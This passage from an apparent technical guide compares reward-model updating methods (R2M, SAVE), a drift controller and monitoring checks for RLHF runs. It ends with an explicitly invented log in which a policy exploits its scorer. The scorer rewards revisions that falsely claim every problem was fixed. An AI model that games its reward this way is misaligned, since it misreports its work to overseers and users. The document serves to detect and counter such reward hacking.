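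On held-out preference data, the original reward model chose correctly 72.3% of the time. Adding the untrained module lowered this to about 69%. Training alongside two different policies raised accuracy to 77.4% and 78.6%. The policies improved too. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and an algorithm similar to GRPO, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 28.4% to 34.5%. Retraining only the scoring layer, without the policy's representations, gave 31.0%.

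These are substantial gains for a method that uses no new labels, but the training pairs come from the reward model's own ranking. If the reward model slightly overrates confident answers, those answers will often be the "better" half of the pair, and training will reinforce the preference. The policy's representations may add useful information, but they don't independently check the ranking.

*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) chooses training examples more cautiously. Its method, SAVE, adds a part to the reward model that predicts the average reward of the policy's answers from the prompt alone. Answers that score clearly above the prediction become positive examples, and those clearly below become negative ones. SAVE drops answers close to the prediction, and it drops the whole prompt if the remaining answers are all positive or all negative. After each update to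 the reward model, SAVE rescores the same answers and trains the policy on the new scores.

| Reward model | Average accuracy on six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Original | 76.0% |
| More training on existing preference data | 76.4% |
| Highest answer against lowest | 76.1% |
| Group's actual mean in place of the prediction | 68.6% |
| SAVE with a frozen policy | 76.5% |
| SAVE | 77.3% |

The on-policy results in the table use answers from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. With a weaker policy, SAVE reached 76.7%. Performance dropped sharply when the group's actual mean replaced the prediction. Unless all the scores are equal, some answers in a group always score above its mean and others below, even if all are good. A separate prediction lets the program recognise such groups and skip them.

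Pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, as R2M does, hardly helped here. This comparison left out the policy's internal representations, so it did not test the full R2M method. Wang and colleagues ran R2M separately and found smaller gains than Huang and colleagues had reported. With the Qwen3 policy, the length-controlled win rate was 51.7% for GRPO alone, 52.0% with R2M and 53.3% with SAVE. The two papers use different judges and reference answers, so the sizes of their gains are not directly comparable.

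SAVE's improvement of 1.3 points is modest, and it also depends on the reward model's own scores. Both methods change the scoring standard at every step, which a slow scorer is meant to avoid. A developer could train the reward model with SAVE and score the policy with a moving average of that model's weights, though neither paper tests this combination.

### A controller for lopsided rewards

A frozen scorer can also stay useful for longer if the training program detects when one aspect of quality starts to dominate. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen preference model that compares answers on three learned dimensions. The method computes a separate advantage for each dimension and sums them.

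At each step, the program measures how much the answers in a group vary on each dimension and converts this to shares of the total. It then compares the current shares a_i with the initial shares b_i:

D = sum over dimensions of a_i × ln(a_i / b_i)

If the shares start equal and become 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, D is about 0.30. That exceeds the paper's threshold of 0.2, so the controller reduces the weight of the first dimension to 0.54 and raises the others to 1.02 and 1.44. It also makes the penalty for diverging from the reference model 50% stronger. Once D falls below the threshold, these settings gradually return to normal.

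The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval for two sizes of preference model.

| Preference model and controller | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion, off | 45.4% | 48.6% | 47.1% | 43.9% | 39.3% |
| 2 billion, on | 45.6% | 48.9% | 51.1% | 50.8% | 50.2% |
| 8 billion, off | 49.7% | 55.9% | 52.8% | 51.5% | 47.8% |
| 8 billion, on | 49.8% | 54.0% | 56.5% | 56.8% | 56.5% |

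By epoch 5, the controller improved results by 8.7 points with the larger preference model and 10.9 with the smaller one, compared with training without it. Compared with the best checkpoint from training without it, the gains were only about 0.9 and 2.5 points, so a developer who could tell when to stop training would need the controller much less.

It is unclear how much of the gain comes from correcting drift. At epoch 3, the uncontrolled runs ended with D at 0.11 and 0.18, both below the threshold of 0.2. Either D had risen above 0.2 earlier and come back down, or something else, such as variation between runs, explains part of the difference. The threshold also needs tuning. With the larger model, a threshold of 0.05 gave 52.4% at epoch 3, slightly worse than with no controller, because the controller corrected changes that were part of normal learning.

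Umer and colleagues don't guarantee that the controller stabilizes. They keep the preference model frozen because retraining it would make the initial shares a poor reference, and updating a scorer during training would cause the same problem. With a rubric judge, a developer could still log each criterion's share of the variation and read some answers when one criterion starts to account for most of it.

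### What to measure during a run

Before training, the developer should collect about 300 pairs of answers, have people mark the better one in each, and keep them out of training. The pairs should vary in quality and include answers with known tricks, such as unnecessary bullet points or praise for themselves. At every synchronisation, or every 50 to 100 updates if H is small, the program should do the following:

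1. Grade the fixed answers with the scorer and compute the drift from its initial scores.
2. Compute the accuracy of both the scorer and the online model on the human labels.
3. Compare the two models' scores for the same answers, and log both the average difference and the rank correlation.
4. Log the spread of raw rewards within each training group and the share of groups in which all rewards are equal. GRPO's advantages are no use for this, because it rescales them to the same spread.

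People should also regularly compare some pairs of recent answers, because the fixed answers cannot reveal a trick that the policy has only just learned.

The drift measure comes from *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*:

drift = 1 − correlation between current and initial scores

The survey suggests rank correlation, which, like GRPO, ignores a uniform rise in scores. It recommends setting the alarm threshold relative to the initial value instead of using a universal one, and it notes that nobody has yet validated the measure. A judge that samples its verdicts will show some drift even if its weights don't change, so the developer should measure this noise by grading the fixed set twice before training.

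A scorer can drift from its initial scores by correcting mistakes in them. Suppose the initial scores had a correlation of 0.6 with human ratings, and the current scores have a correlation of 0.8. The correlation between the two sets of scores could then be anywhere from 0 to 0.96, so drift, which is one minus that correlation, could be anywhere from 0.04 to 1 even though the scorer has improved. Low drift doesn't prove safety either, because a frozen scorer has no drift beyond sampling noise, however badly the policy is exploiting it.

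The measurements are most useful in combination:

| Pattern | Likely problem | First response |
|---|---|---|
| More equal rewards, while people still see differences and the online model grades recent answers better | Stale scorer | Follow faster |
| Accuracy steady on fixed pairs but falling on recent ones | Exploitation | Add labels for recent answers, and consider going back to an earlier checkpoint |
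| Online model's accuracy falling on fixed pairs, with the scorer's falling later | Inherited drift | Stop scorer updates and add labelled grading practice |
| Online model's accuracy swinging up and down | Overcorrection | Follow more slowly |

### An invented log

The following invented log comes from a run of the critique loop with a frozen policy, in which the scorer follows the feedback provider at m = 0.99 and H = 1. The developer has left out the labelled grading task. There are 300 fixed pairs, and at each check people compare 200 new pairs of revisions.

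| Update | Mean gain | Drift | Scorer, fixed pairs | Online model, fixed pairs | Scorer, recent pairs | Groups with equal rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 78% | 78% | 77% | 6% |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 80% | 82% | 79% | 7% |
| 200 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 82% | 81% | 78% | 8% |
| 300 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 81% | 75% | 71% | 8% |

Up to update 200, drift rises to six times the noise level while the scorer's accuracy improves, so an alarm based on drift alone might have stopped a healthy run.

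At update 300, the mean gain is still rising and the scorer looks fine on the fixed pairs, but the online model's accuracy has dropped by six points. If 30 of its verdicts became wrong and 12 became right, the standard error of that change is about two points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The seven-point fall on recent pairs is weaker evidence by itself because its standard error is about four points. The developer therefore reads the 58 recent pairs that the scorer got wrong. In 41 of them, the scorer preferred a revision that ended with a claim that every problem had been fixed.

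If the scorer followed the online model faster, it would pick up that model's worse grading sooner. Following more slowly would delay this, but the scorer already overrates these claims. Resetting only the scorer to its weights from update 200 would help briefly, but at m = 0.99 the scorer would move halfway back to the online model in 69 updates. The feedback provider would also still be requesting the claims.

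The developer decides to anchor the scorer by restoring both models and the optimiser state from update 200, then adding the labelled grading task, whose examples include the 58 misjudged pairs. Those pairs can no longer serve as a test, so people label new ones for later checks. The developer keeps m at 0.99, because changing it too would make the effect of the labels harder to see.

At the next check, 100 updates later, the online model should still be right on about 81% of the fixed pairs, and the scorer's accuracy on recent pairs should be close to 78%. If the online model's accuracy falls again, the developer should freeze the scorer at its update-200 weights and keep having people check recent answers. If only the accuracy on recent pairs falls, the feedback provider has probably found another weakness, which the labels should also cover.
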